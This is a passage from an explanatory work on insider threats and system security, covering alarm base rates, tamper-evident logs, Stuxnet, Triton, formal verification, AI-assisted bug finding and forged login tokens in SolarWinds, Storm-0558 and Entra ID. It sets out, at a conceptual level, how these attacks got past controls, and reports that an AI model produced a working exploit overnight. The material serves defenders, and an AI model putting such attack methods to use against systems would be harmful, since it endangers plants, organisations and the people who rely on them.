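Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because they went badly, and did not count organisations that made the same assumptions and came to no harm. Their list therefore shows how security can fail, but not how often each mistake leads to disaster.

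In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Background checks could not have revealed the threat to the families, because it arose that week. The two-person rule gave little protection because the gang coerced both managers at once.

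Snowden's case supports the same lesson less strongly. He passed a background review in 2011, but it was a poor one by the House Intelligence Committee's account. The investigators never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA and found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. A competent review might have turned up the CIA's concerns about him.

The lesson about warning signs fits Fort Hood closely. The Army's detailed files on Hasan stayed at each base, where staff destroyed them when he moved on, and the evaluations that went with him were all positive. His colleagues at Walter Reed, the Army hospital where he was a psychiatrist, knew he would soon transfer, so they had little reason to begin the long, unpleasant process of removing him. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he was writing to a suspected terrorist, but each believed the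 other was monitoring the messages.

Hasan's warning signs were unusually plain. Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't by itself justify watching anyone who causes concern. An employer also needs to know how many harmless employees cause the same concern.

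### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 employees and one of them is malicious. It buys software that flags suspicious behaviour. The software has a 90 per cent chance of flagging a malicious employee and a 1 per cent chance of flagging an honest one. On average, it produces:

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

real alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

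A flagged employee has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the culprit. The chance is this low because honest employees far outnumber malicious ones, and the same would be true of almost any rare offence. Software that caught every malicious employee would raise the chance only to about 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the alarms to be real, the software could flag no more than about one honest employee in 11,000.

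The workload grows if the software makes a new assessment every month. At 100 false alarms a month and two days for each inquiry, the organisation needs 2,400 working days a year, or about eleven full-time investigators. The inquiries can also do harm, because an honest employee who learns that she was investigated for no good reason has had a bad experience at work. In the sabotage study, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

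People who get frequent false alarms tend to stop checking them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and set off several detectors. The site's new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Nobody responded until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. The protesters were outsiders and may have been lucky, but an insider would have known that the guards no longer checked the alarms.

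### Getting better alarms

An organisation can reduce false alarms by combining signals. If it investigates only when two detectors agree, and the detectors make independent errors, the chance of flagging an honest employee falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, or about one false alarm among 10,000 people. The chance of catching the malicious employee falls to 81 per cent, but about 45 per cent of the alarms are now real.

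Independence between detectors is hard to achieve. An administrator who is moving a department's files to a new server will copy a lot of data and may work late, so detectors for large transfers and for odd hours may both flag her. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the honest employees flagged by the first, about 20 false alarms remain and only 4 per cent of the alarms are real. Signals from different parts of working life are more useful. Snowden's visits to his old building might have meant little to the guards, and his large drive little to the administrators, but someone who knew about both would have had more reason to question him.

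The organisation can also watch fewer people and actions. Suppose only 50 employees can copy secret files to removable media, and the malicious employee is one of them. Applied to that group, the original detector gives an average of about 0.5 false alarms, and about 65 per cent of its alarms are real. The gain depends on choosing the right group. A list of employees with special access would have included Snowden, but not necessarily the colleagues whose credentials he used.

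An organisation can also set up a decoy, which is a file or account that no honest person has a reason to use, and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. For example, the plant with the toxic pump hall could store a false list of override codes in a folder that nobody needs for work. If the decoy catches the insider only half the time, and one honest employee in 10,000 opens it by mistake, a third of the alarms will be real, about 37 times the share with the original software.

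A decoy has to look worth stealing without attracting people who are merely curious. Backup and search programs open files indiscriminately, so the organisation has to exclude them from the alarm. The committee said Snowden copied everything he could reach from the NSA's internal web pages, so he would probably have picked up a decoy there. But an insider who runs the system may know which files are decoys, or may have placed them herself, so someone outside her team has to place the decoys and receive the alarms.

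### Records that the insider cannot rewrite

An administrator who can delete entries from a log can hide what she has done. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash, a short number that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly construct other data that gives the same one. Each new entry in the log gets a hash that also depends on the one before:

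new hash = hash of (new entry + previous hash)

If the engineer at the plant opens the pump hall on Tuesday and deletes the log entry on Friday, the hashes after the gap no longer match the entries. But if she controls the log, she can recalculate every hash since Tuesday in a few seconds and make the log look consistent again.

The plant can prevent this by sending the latest hash every hour to an auditor the engineer has no power over. If she alters the log, it will not match the hashes the auditor already has. She can still change anything recorded since the last delivery, so more frequent deliveries leave her less to alter. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the plant's business, but the auditor needs a full copy of the log to restore a deleted entry.

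The auditor also has to compare the hashes, or an altered log will go unnoticed. Seals depend on inspection too, and researchers defeated 120 types in ways that the usual inspections would have missed. A matching hash doesn't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. At Maroochy, even an unaltered log would have shown commands from station 14 that station 14 never sent.

Independent records helped to convict Boden. He argued that faults or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages, but his laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log, which Boden did not control. Hanssen's searches for his own name would also have been a useful signal if someone outside his part of the FBI had been reading a record of them. Some honest employees look themselves up out of curiosity, but few do it repeatedly while working in counterintelligence.

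### Prevention, deterrence and detection

A controller can prevent a harmful action only if its designer foresaw the action and the insider cannot alter the controller. The designer does not need to know the insider's motive, and the insider does not need to fear punishment. Prevention is difficult because many harmful actions are also part of somebody's job. The NSA could not forbid its administrators to move files, although it could have forbidden them to take files out without a second person.

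Deterrence works only on someone who expects to be identified and cares about the consequences. Suppose an insider stands to gain £100,000 from a theft and regards punishment as equivalent to losing £1 million. If she weighs the two rationally, she will refrain when she thinks the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. Her decision depends on her own estimate, so monitoring that nobody knows about does not deter anyone. The Justice Department's report on Hanssen listed among his reasons a belief that he could "get away with it". Snowden, by contrast, named himself as the source four days after the first articles, when he was already in Hong Kong. The Northern Bank managers feared for their families more than they feared any penalty the bank could impose.

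Detection needs a record, someone who reads it, and enough time to act. It helped at Maroochy even after 74 days, because the attacks stopped when Boden was arrested. Once a document has been copied, detection may identify the thief but cannot make its contents secret again. Bunn and Sagan compare searching for nuclear material that has left its site to looking for a needle in a haystack.

An employer therefore has most reason to pay for prevention where the harm is quick and permanent, even if it inconveniences honest staff. For example, a day's wait before every bulk transfer of secret files would leave time to stop a theft, as a delayed override does on a vault. Detection is better suited to common, reversible actions, such as changing a pump setting.

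### The 2026 guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a new edition of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, the first revision since 2020. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, CISA expects a good programme to identify the organisation's most valuable assets, assess the risk that individual insiders pose, and control and track access. The programme should also consider potential victims and weak points, and work directly with people who may be moving towards harm.

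Starting with the most valuable assets limits false alarms by narrowing what the organisation has to watch. Working with people early also helps, because a manager who asks a troubled employee how things are going does little damage if the employee turns out to be harmless. An organisation can therefore start a conversation on much weaker evidence than it would need for a suspension.

Security Today reports that CISA also wants physical security, personnel, computing, legal and privacy staff to share what they know in one group. This addresses the failure at Fort Hood, where each office had only part of the information. The group still has to avoid counting the same problem several times. One quarrel with a manager may show up in a personnel file, a colleague's report and a change in working hours, but these are not three independent signs of malice.

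The guide cites research that puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, a week longer than Boden's campaign lasted. The same research estimated the average annual cost of such incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million in 2023. The new edition also covers the use of AI to deceive employees but, according to SecureWorld, not AI agents as insiders.

When employees leave involuntarily, CISA recommends removing their physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted visits afterwards. Recovering equipment would have taken away Boden's station computer. But he had resigned, and he worked for a contractor, so a council that applied these steps only to its own dismissed staff would have missed him. Abrams and Weiss recommended that contracts hold a supplier's staff to the same security rules as direct employees. DCSA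 (2026), which oversees security at American defence contractors, requires those with access to secrets to run their own insider threat programmes and report worrying information about their employees.

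## Exploited control software and verified code, 2010 to 2026

Boden and Snowden used genuine equipment and permissions, and the systems they attacked mostly worked as designed. An intruder can also get past a restriction through a flaw in the program that enforces it. An exploit is the use of such a flaw to make software or hardware do what its rules forbid.

### How an exploit differs from a stolen credential

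When a thief presents a stolen badge at the pump hall, the controller applies its access rule correctly and opens the door. The plant can end the problem by cancelling the badge. An intruder with an exploit may have no badge. The access rule would refuse her, but a flaw lets her request reach the lock without being checked, or lets her change the program that applies the rule. A true reference monitor would prevent both, but few real programs meet that standard. The plant has to repair the program, and until it does, anyone who learns of the flaw can use it.

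Strangers can reach some flaws because a program has to do some work before it can check who they are. The hall's controller must read the badge's message before it can look up the number, so any mistake in the code that reads messages is open to people without a valid badge. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the AI company Anthropic had its language model, Claude, examine 25 major open-source projects. All 11 of those that serve authenticated users exposed code to strangers unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, a stranger's message could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the server's settings allowed it, which they did not by default.

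### Stuxnet and the recorded readings

In 2010 the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found the malicious program now called Stuxnet. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) worked out from the code what the attackers had tried to do.

The Natanz plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors often broke. When a centrifuge vibrated too much, a protection system closed the valves around it and released excess gas pressure, so the others could keep running.

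An early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of this protection system. It placed itself between the sensors and the plant's program, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it made the pressure rise. The plant's program kept running but received only the old readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any alarm software would have received the same 21 seconds of readings.

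A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead and hid this more crudely. It suspended the plant's program for up to an hour at a time. That program normally updated the speed stored in the controller's memory, so a screen reading the memory would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner found that only the earlier version replayed recordings, although popular accounts often say the later one did too. He thought staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

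Both versions of Stuxnet violated the assumption that the values in a controller's memory describe the machine. At the pump hall, an insider who tampers with a gas detector gives a correct program a false reading. At Natanz, the false values came from inside the controller, so the detectors could be working perfectly. A separate gauge with its own wiring and display would have shown different values from the screens.

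Someone had submitted the early version of Stuxnet to the antivirus site VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The later version was easier to notice because it copied itself between Windows computers, using several previously unknown flaws and stolen digital certificates. It still contained the older attack code, so Langner could study both. He did not know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and conceded that the problems at Natanz in 2009 might have had another cause.

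### Triton and the key switch

Many plants have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when something goes wrong. In June and August 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East with malicious software called Triton. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

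The intruders moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to its safety controllers, Triconex models made by Schneider Electric. They altered the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, in the controllers' memory. This gave them complete remote control of the equipment meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

A physical switch on each controller could have prevented the Triton attack. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that the controller accepts new programs only when its key is turned to PROGRAM. The plant had left the key in that position. Leaving it there saves an engineer a trip to the cabinet before the next change, much as bypassing a safety guard saves a machine operator a few seconds. SecurityWeek reports that Schneider Electric advised customers not to leave controllers in that mode when nobody was configuring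 them.

The attack therefore depended on two assumptions being wrong: that an intruder on the plant's networks could not reach the safety system, and that the key would be in PROGRAM only while an engineer was at work. Turning the key back afterwards would not have locked the intruders out. According to *HatMan*, CISA's analysis of the software, the hidden code responded to them whatever the key's position.

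Bugs in the Triton malware led to its discovery. They caused an anomaly, which several of the safety controllers detected, putting the plant into a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the malware. Treating an unexplained fault as a danger protected the plant, as it does at CERN, but a more careful programmer might not have caused a fault. The intruders later got into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

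### Separate systems, one-way links and switches

A separate safety system helps most when controlling the ordinary system doesn't help an intruder take over the safety system. Suppose the yearly chance of losing control of each system is 2 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.04 per cent, or once in 2,500 years. If a quarter of the intruders who take over the ordinary system can also take over the safety system through a shared network, the chance is at least 0.5 per cent, or once in 200 years. CERN's hard-wired loop is more independent than a second computer, but a wired circuit can apply only simple rules, and changing them means rewiring it.

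The FBI recommends putting safety systems on an isolated network, with a one-way link to any other system that needs their data. Some of these links use an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the safety system's end and only a receiver at the other. Staff in the plant's office can then see the pressure in a tank but cannot send anything back to the safety controller.

Engineers still have to load new programs, usually from a laptop or a memory stick. Langner thought the early version of Stuxnet had travelled this way, on the equipment of people with legitimate access who may not have known they were carrying it. The FBI advises plants to scan such devices before use. A scan is good at finding malicious software that somebody has already identified, but nobody had identified Stuxnet in 2007. An altered controller can also send false readings to the office through the one-way link.

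A key switch protects a controller from anyone who is not physically present, as long as staff turn the key back from PROGRAM mode. The FBI therefore recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in that mode. The alarm should not rely on the switch position reported by the controller, because altered firmware could falsify it. The switch also does not protect against an engineer authorised to hold the key.

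### Checking what a controller runs

A manufacturer can sign its firmware so that devices reject anyone else's. It calculates a hash of the program and signs the hash with a secret key. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If an intruder alters the program, the signature no longer matches.

A digital signature shows that someone with the signing key approved a program, but not that the program is free of flaws or that the person was entitled to use the key. Windows accepted Stuxnet's drivers as legitimate because they were signed with stolen certificates. A weakness in the cryptography could also let an intruder forge a signature without stealing a key.

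Secure start-up applies the same check each time a device is switched on. A small program fixed in the chip, known as the root of trust, checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a known good copy. All later checks depend on the root of trust. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (December 2026) reported that a mistake in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a root of trust for chips, could have let unverified firmware run. Caliptra's developers have since patched the flaw.

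Secure start-up also cannot detect a change that an intruder makes after the controller has started. Triton altered firmware in the memory of running controllers, so the stored copy could have passed every check at the last start. An industrial controller may run for months or years between restarts.

Remote attestation allows a computer elsewhere to check what a device is running. While the device starts, a protected part of it records a hash of each program it loads. The checking computer later sends a random number, and the protected part answers with a signed report:

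report = signature on (recorded hashes + random number)

The checking computer compares the hashes with those of approved programs. Without the random number, an intruder could record an accurate report and resend it after altering the device, as Stuxnet did with sensor readings.

A plant could use attestation to refuse commands from any controller whose software had changed. But if the device takes its hashes only at start-up, attestation misses later changes, as secure start-up does. Attestation also identifies a program without showing whether it has flaws. Someone has to keep the list of approved programs up to date, and an insider who can edit that list can add her own program to it.

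FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators, produces a mathematical proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply, so a user can check the origin of that reply instead of the machine that produced it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking the proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, which is too much for routine use. The proof would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it does not show that the reply is correct.

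### Proving that a program keeps its rule

All these checks show that a controller runs the program its owner approved. Formal verification is a way to show that the program does what it should. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of how the program must behave, and then proves mathematically that the program satisfies it in every case. Software called a proof assistant checks each step of the proof.

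The lock on the pump hall can serve as a small example. The engineer wants to prove this rule:

if the door is unlocked, the latest gas reading is below the limit

Suppose the program starts with the door locked and can then do three things: unlock the door for a valid badge if the latest gas reading is below the limit, lock the door when someone shuts it, and store each new reading. To prove the rule, the engineer shows that it is true at the start and that none of these actions can make it false.

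Starting, unlocking and locking all preserve the rule, but storing a reading can break it. If the door is unlocked when a high reading arrives, the program stores the number and leaves the door unlocked. The proof fails at that step, so the engineer can see what is missing. Once she makes the program lock the door whenever it stores a high reading, every action preserves the rule, so the rule holds after any number of actions in any order. Someone who tested the badges and the gas readings separately could have missed this flaw.

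However, the proof covers the detector's reading rather than the gas that people in the hall breathe. If the detector fails, the last low reading stays in memory, and the program can follow the rule while the hall fills with gas. The specification should also have required a recent reading. Metz writes more generally in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

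### The seL4 kernel

Formal verification of real software used to take years of expert work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core that does as little as possible beyond keeping other programs apart). Its proof took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the whole project, including design and documentation, at about 25. The researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of program, or about 27 to one. At that ratio, the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions that Anderson's panel found in GCOS III would have needed several million lines of proof.

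According to *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, the proof leaves out about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and 1,200 lines that run while the system starts. It assumes that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that devices that can write directly to memory, such as certain network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak covers data stored in the kernel, but not what an observer could infer from how long operations take.

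On some processors the proof extends to the machine code, so users do not have to trust the compiler. This is a strong answer to Thompson's argument about compilers, because if a compiler inserted a trap door, the machine code would not match the verified source and the check would fail. The developers advise anyone who doubts the result to worry about the assumptions rather than the proof.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

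AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

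Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic restated the expected results of 239 of these tests as properties that the compiled programs must have for every input under 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs show that the compiled test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also fixed some bugs that blocked the proofs.

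Intruders often take over programs by exploiting memory errors, so ruling these errors out is valuable. But a program can be wrong without crashing. For example, a door controller that opened for every badge would satisfy all these properties. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests call, and only in programs that do one thing at a time. They rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so the guarantee may not hold if the real processor or Linux behaves differently.

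Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that somebody has proved. A proof assistant can check a billion lines of proof that no human will read, but people still have to check that the definitions describe the real system. A verified program can also fail because of the software beneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in supporting code that the program needed in order to run but the proof had not covered.

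Settings can also undo a check. In one project that Claude examined, one option required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. The developers meant a second option to delay that check, but it switched the check off. The program accepted both options together without a warning, and nobody noticed the problem for 21 years. A proof that covered only the first option would not have revealed it.

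### Faster searches for flaws

AI has also become much better at finding the mistakes that proofs are meant to rule out. Anthropic tested nine of its models on 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it should follow. Each model received the source code from before the repair and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. Many of the bugs were already public, so Anthropic also asked each model what it remembered about them. Help Net Security reports results for three of the models.

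| Model | Bugs found, out of 21 | Bugs found among the 9 that no model remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

Memory probably accounts for some of the improvement, since the newest model found a larger share of the bugs that at least one model remembered than of the nine that none did. But it still found five of those nine, a large improvement from zero. The tests also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs, 127 of them apparently unknown to the developers.

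The models did far better when the researchers told them which rule each program was supposed to follow. An earlier version of Mythos found 20 bugs when reviewing the code this way, up from 11. This gives defenders some advantage over outsiders, because a plant's engineers already know what the controller is supposed to refuse, but a determined insider knows it too.

AI tools are already helping defenders find flaws. Canonical's *Finding the blind spot* describes one that took less than a day to find three critical flaws in LXD, the company's software for running isolated systems on a shared computer. Human reviewers had missed them for years. Anthropic's models also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks certain programs and is meant to refuse any that would be dangerous to run in the core of the operating system.

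The same skill helps attackers. Anthropic reported that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories made no specific commitments. Some of them sell AI or security products and so have a commercial interest in the subject, but the test results support the warning.

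Industrial controllers may have been harder targets for AI than browsers or Linux. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on widely used software like that in their training data, and are probably weakest on specialised equipment. An attacker who already knows the equipment could still use a model to search it much faster. Axios reports that AI has sharply reduced the time attackers need to study industrial systems, and that someone attacked American water systems with a script apparently written by an AI. In 2013, Langner had already predicted that experts would package such attacks into easy-to-use tools and that the skill needed to use them would "drop dramatically", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*.

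### Controllers that go years without an update

A software fix protects a controller only if someone installs it. In June 2018, Schneider Electric corrected the flaw that Triton had used, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that plants were still using the older versions. Updating a controller often means stopping the process it runs, and a faulty update could stop the process again at a worse time.

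Suppose a plant installs updates only during a maintenance shutdown every two years. A repair released at a random time waits 12 months on average to be installed. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the repaired one. Suppose they then need six months to turn it into a working exploit. Three quarters of the repairs wait longer than that, by nine months on average, so the plant is exposed for an average of 0.75 × 9, or about 6.8, months per flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' work to a day, the average rises to almost 12 months. For an office that updates its computers every month, the same change raises the average exposure from zero to about two weeks.

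More frequent updates would reduce the plant's exposure, but each one requires somebody to turn the key to PROGRAM and connect a laptop, which is the opportunity Stuxnet and Triton needed. Between shutdowns, the plant can protect itself further by making flaws harder to reach. Disconnecting an unused service protects against every flaw in it, including those only an attacker has found. Anthropic recommended this approach after reviewing the 25 projects, and OpenSSH's developers responded by putting about a fifth of its code beyond the reach of strangers. If a controller is too old to update, the plant can put a newer device in front of it that passes on only the few commands the process needs. That device will need updates too, but staff can usually replace it without stopping the pumps.

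## Forged credentials, 2020 to 2026

Even a flawless controller will admit an intruder whose credential looks genuine. In large organisations, doors and programs usually rely on a central login service to authenticate people. The service issues each person a token, a digital credential that lists facts about its holder and carries the service's signature. Anyone who can forge that signature can get past every door and program that relies on it.

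### What a recipient has to check

Suppose the plant with the toxic pump hall replaces its badges with tokens on employees' phones. The engineer logs in with a password and a fingerprint, and the login service sends her phone a token.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The plant's login service |
| Holder | Engineer 4417 |
| Recipient | The pump hall's door controller |
| Scope | Open the door, but not change its settings |
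| Valid | 8:00 to 8:10 |
| Signature | A number calculated from all the other fields with the signing key |

As with signed firmware, the controller uses the issuer's public key to detect any change to the token. But a genuine signature is only the start of the check:

accept the token = signature genuine AND issuer trusted AND recipient correct AND not expired AND scope sufficient AND not revoked

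Each condition blocks a different misuse. A contractor's login service also produces genuine signatures, so the controller has to check that the signer is one accepted at this door. If it ignored the recipient field, whoever runs the canteen till could collect the engineers' tokens and use them at the pump hall. The scope prevents anyone from using a door-opening token to change the gas limit.

The controller needs only the token and the public key to check everything except revocation. To learn whether the plant dismissed the engineer two minutes ago, it has to query the login service. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guideline, calls a system stateless if recipients decide from the token alone and stateful if they query a central server. Stateless systems cope better with heavy traffic and work between organisations,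 but their tokens are harder to cancel once the service has issued them.

### What the signing key is worth

The door controller relies on the token's signature as evidence that the login service checked the engineer's password or fingerprint, which the controller itself never receives. Someone who has the signing key can therefore forge a token in the plant manager's name without the manager logging in, and a stronger login procedure would not prevent this.

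An administrator who maintains the login service may have no permission to enter the pump hall. If she can copy the key that signs access tokens, she can enter as anyone with permission. She can satisfy a two-person rule alone by writing tokens for two people. Cancelling one employee's access does not stop her, because she can use another name, and the door's log will show that name instead of hers. She can get around every rule that relies on tokens. The gas limit still keeps her out, as long as changing it takes more than a token.

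In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo says that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. Investigators have to look for other signs, such as an access request with a token that the login service has no record of issuing.

### SolarWinds: forged assertions

In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in network management software made by the company SolarWinds. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the intruders compromised thousands of organisations, including US federal agencies.

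Some of these organisations ran their own login service using Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services. The intruders took over administrator accounts that controlled it, stole its signing credentials and used them to forge login assertions, signed statements that do the same job as tokens. With these they read valuable email without passing the additional login checks that protected it.

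The email systems that accepted these assertions were working correctly. The assertions had a genuine signature and the right issuer, so a more careful recipient would have accepted them too. The failure was in protecting the signing key. Administrators of the login service could reach it, so an intruder with an administrator's account had the same access as a dishonest administrator.

### Storm-0558: an old key for the wrong accounts

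In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email that Microsoft stored for 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents for the US government.

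Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Two separate failures made it useful seven years later. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the procedure contributed to a large outage. The responsible staff got no automatic alerts about the age of the keys in use.

The other failure was in checking the token's issuer. Customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's public keys, so Microsoft listed its consumer and business keys together, but it did not adequately update the software that programs used to tell them apart. As a result, the business email service confirmed that a token had a valid Microsoft signature, but not that the key was valid for business accounts. The board concluded that a working check of the key would have kept the intruders from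 reaching the State Department or any other business customer.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group used a quantum computer and that an insider stole the key during its creation. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the announcement. Microsoft found no sign of a malicious insider and thought one unlikely, but this is limited reassurance because it had no logs showing how or when the key left.

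The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of each access to a mailbox. Its analysts had written a rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, to flag any program that read a mailbox it did not normally read. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June 2023. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft. Few if any other victims had the same log. The board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs.

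After Microsoft cancelled the key, any further use of it had to be hostile, which helped investigators trace the intruders. Warning the victims was harder, because some took Microsoft's messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon distrusted an email telling him to change his password, so he sensibly ignored its link and changed the password directly, though the intruders had never needed it.

### Entra ID: a genuine token from another organisation

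In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, that could be exploited without a stolen signing key. Microsoft's own services used undocumented tokens, called Actor tokens, to act for users when communicating with each other. Mollema reports in *One Token to rule them all* that an older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. With a token from his own test organisation, he could have acted as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any other organisation.

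The separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments were probably the exceptions. Mollema had no access to them, but they use their own signing keys, so a token from outside would probably have failed there. Microsoft now restricts an AI agent's tokens to the agent's own organisation, but such a limit works only if every recipient checks it.

An Actor token was valid for 24 hours, nobody could revoke it in that time, and it bypassed the conditions that customers had set for logging in. Entra ID did not log the issuing of these tokens, and the interface did not log who read data through it. An intruder's changes would usually have left a record, but under a real administrator's name.

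Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. According to SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise*, neither he nor Microsoft found evidence that anyone had abused it. Microsoft based its finding on its internal records, and customers have little means of confirming it.

### Keys that nobody can copy

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a signing key and signs on request without releasing the key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require one for federal systems in the highest risk category, and some form of hardware protection for those in the middle category. An intruder who takes over the login service can still have the module sign a false token, but she cannot copy the key, so she can't forge any more tokens once the plant removes her from the service. The module can also record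 every signature it makes in the meantime.

Organisations also copy keys to back them up or to share work among several machines, and each copy needs the same protection. The NIST draft recommends that at least two people take part in any manual handling of keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board conceded that traditional modules may not be practical at the scale of the largest cloud services.

Threshold signing divides the key itself, so that several computers have to cooperate on each signature. A small example with RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this is possible. Let the public key consist of the numbers 33 and 3, let the secret key be 7, and let the message be the number 2. The signer raises the message to the secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

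2^7 = 128, which leaves 29

The recipient raises the signature to the public power and gets the message back:

29^3 = 24,389, which leaves 2

The secret 7 can also be split into 3 and 4, with each part given to a different computer. One calculates 2^3 = 8 and the other 2^4 = 16. Multiplying the results gives 128, which again leaves a remainder of 29. The two computers have produced the right signature without either ever holding the number 7. In Blakley and Shamir's scheme, whoever combines the holders' points learns the secret, but in threshold signing nobody learns it, even when it is used. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and choose the parts at random.

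An intruder then has to control both computers, or however many the scheme requires. This adds little protection if one administrator runs them all, or if each computer signs whatever the login service sends, because controlling the login service is then enough. The second computer needs its own evidence that the engineer logged in. People can't review every token a busy service signs, but they can reasonably approve rare events, such as the creation of a new signing key.

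### Shorter lives for keys and tokens

Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one works. The board suggested replacing them automatically and often, for example monthly. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for about two more weeks on average, compared with the years Storm-0558 may have had. Recipients must also stop accepting the old key, which Microsoft failed to ensure. Replacement does not help if the thief still has access and can take the next key.

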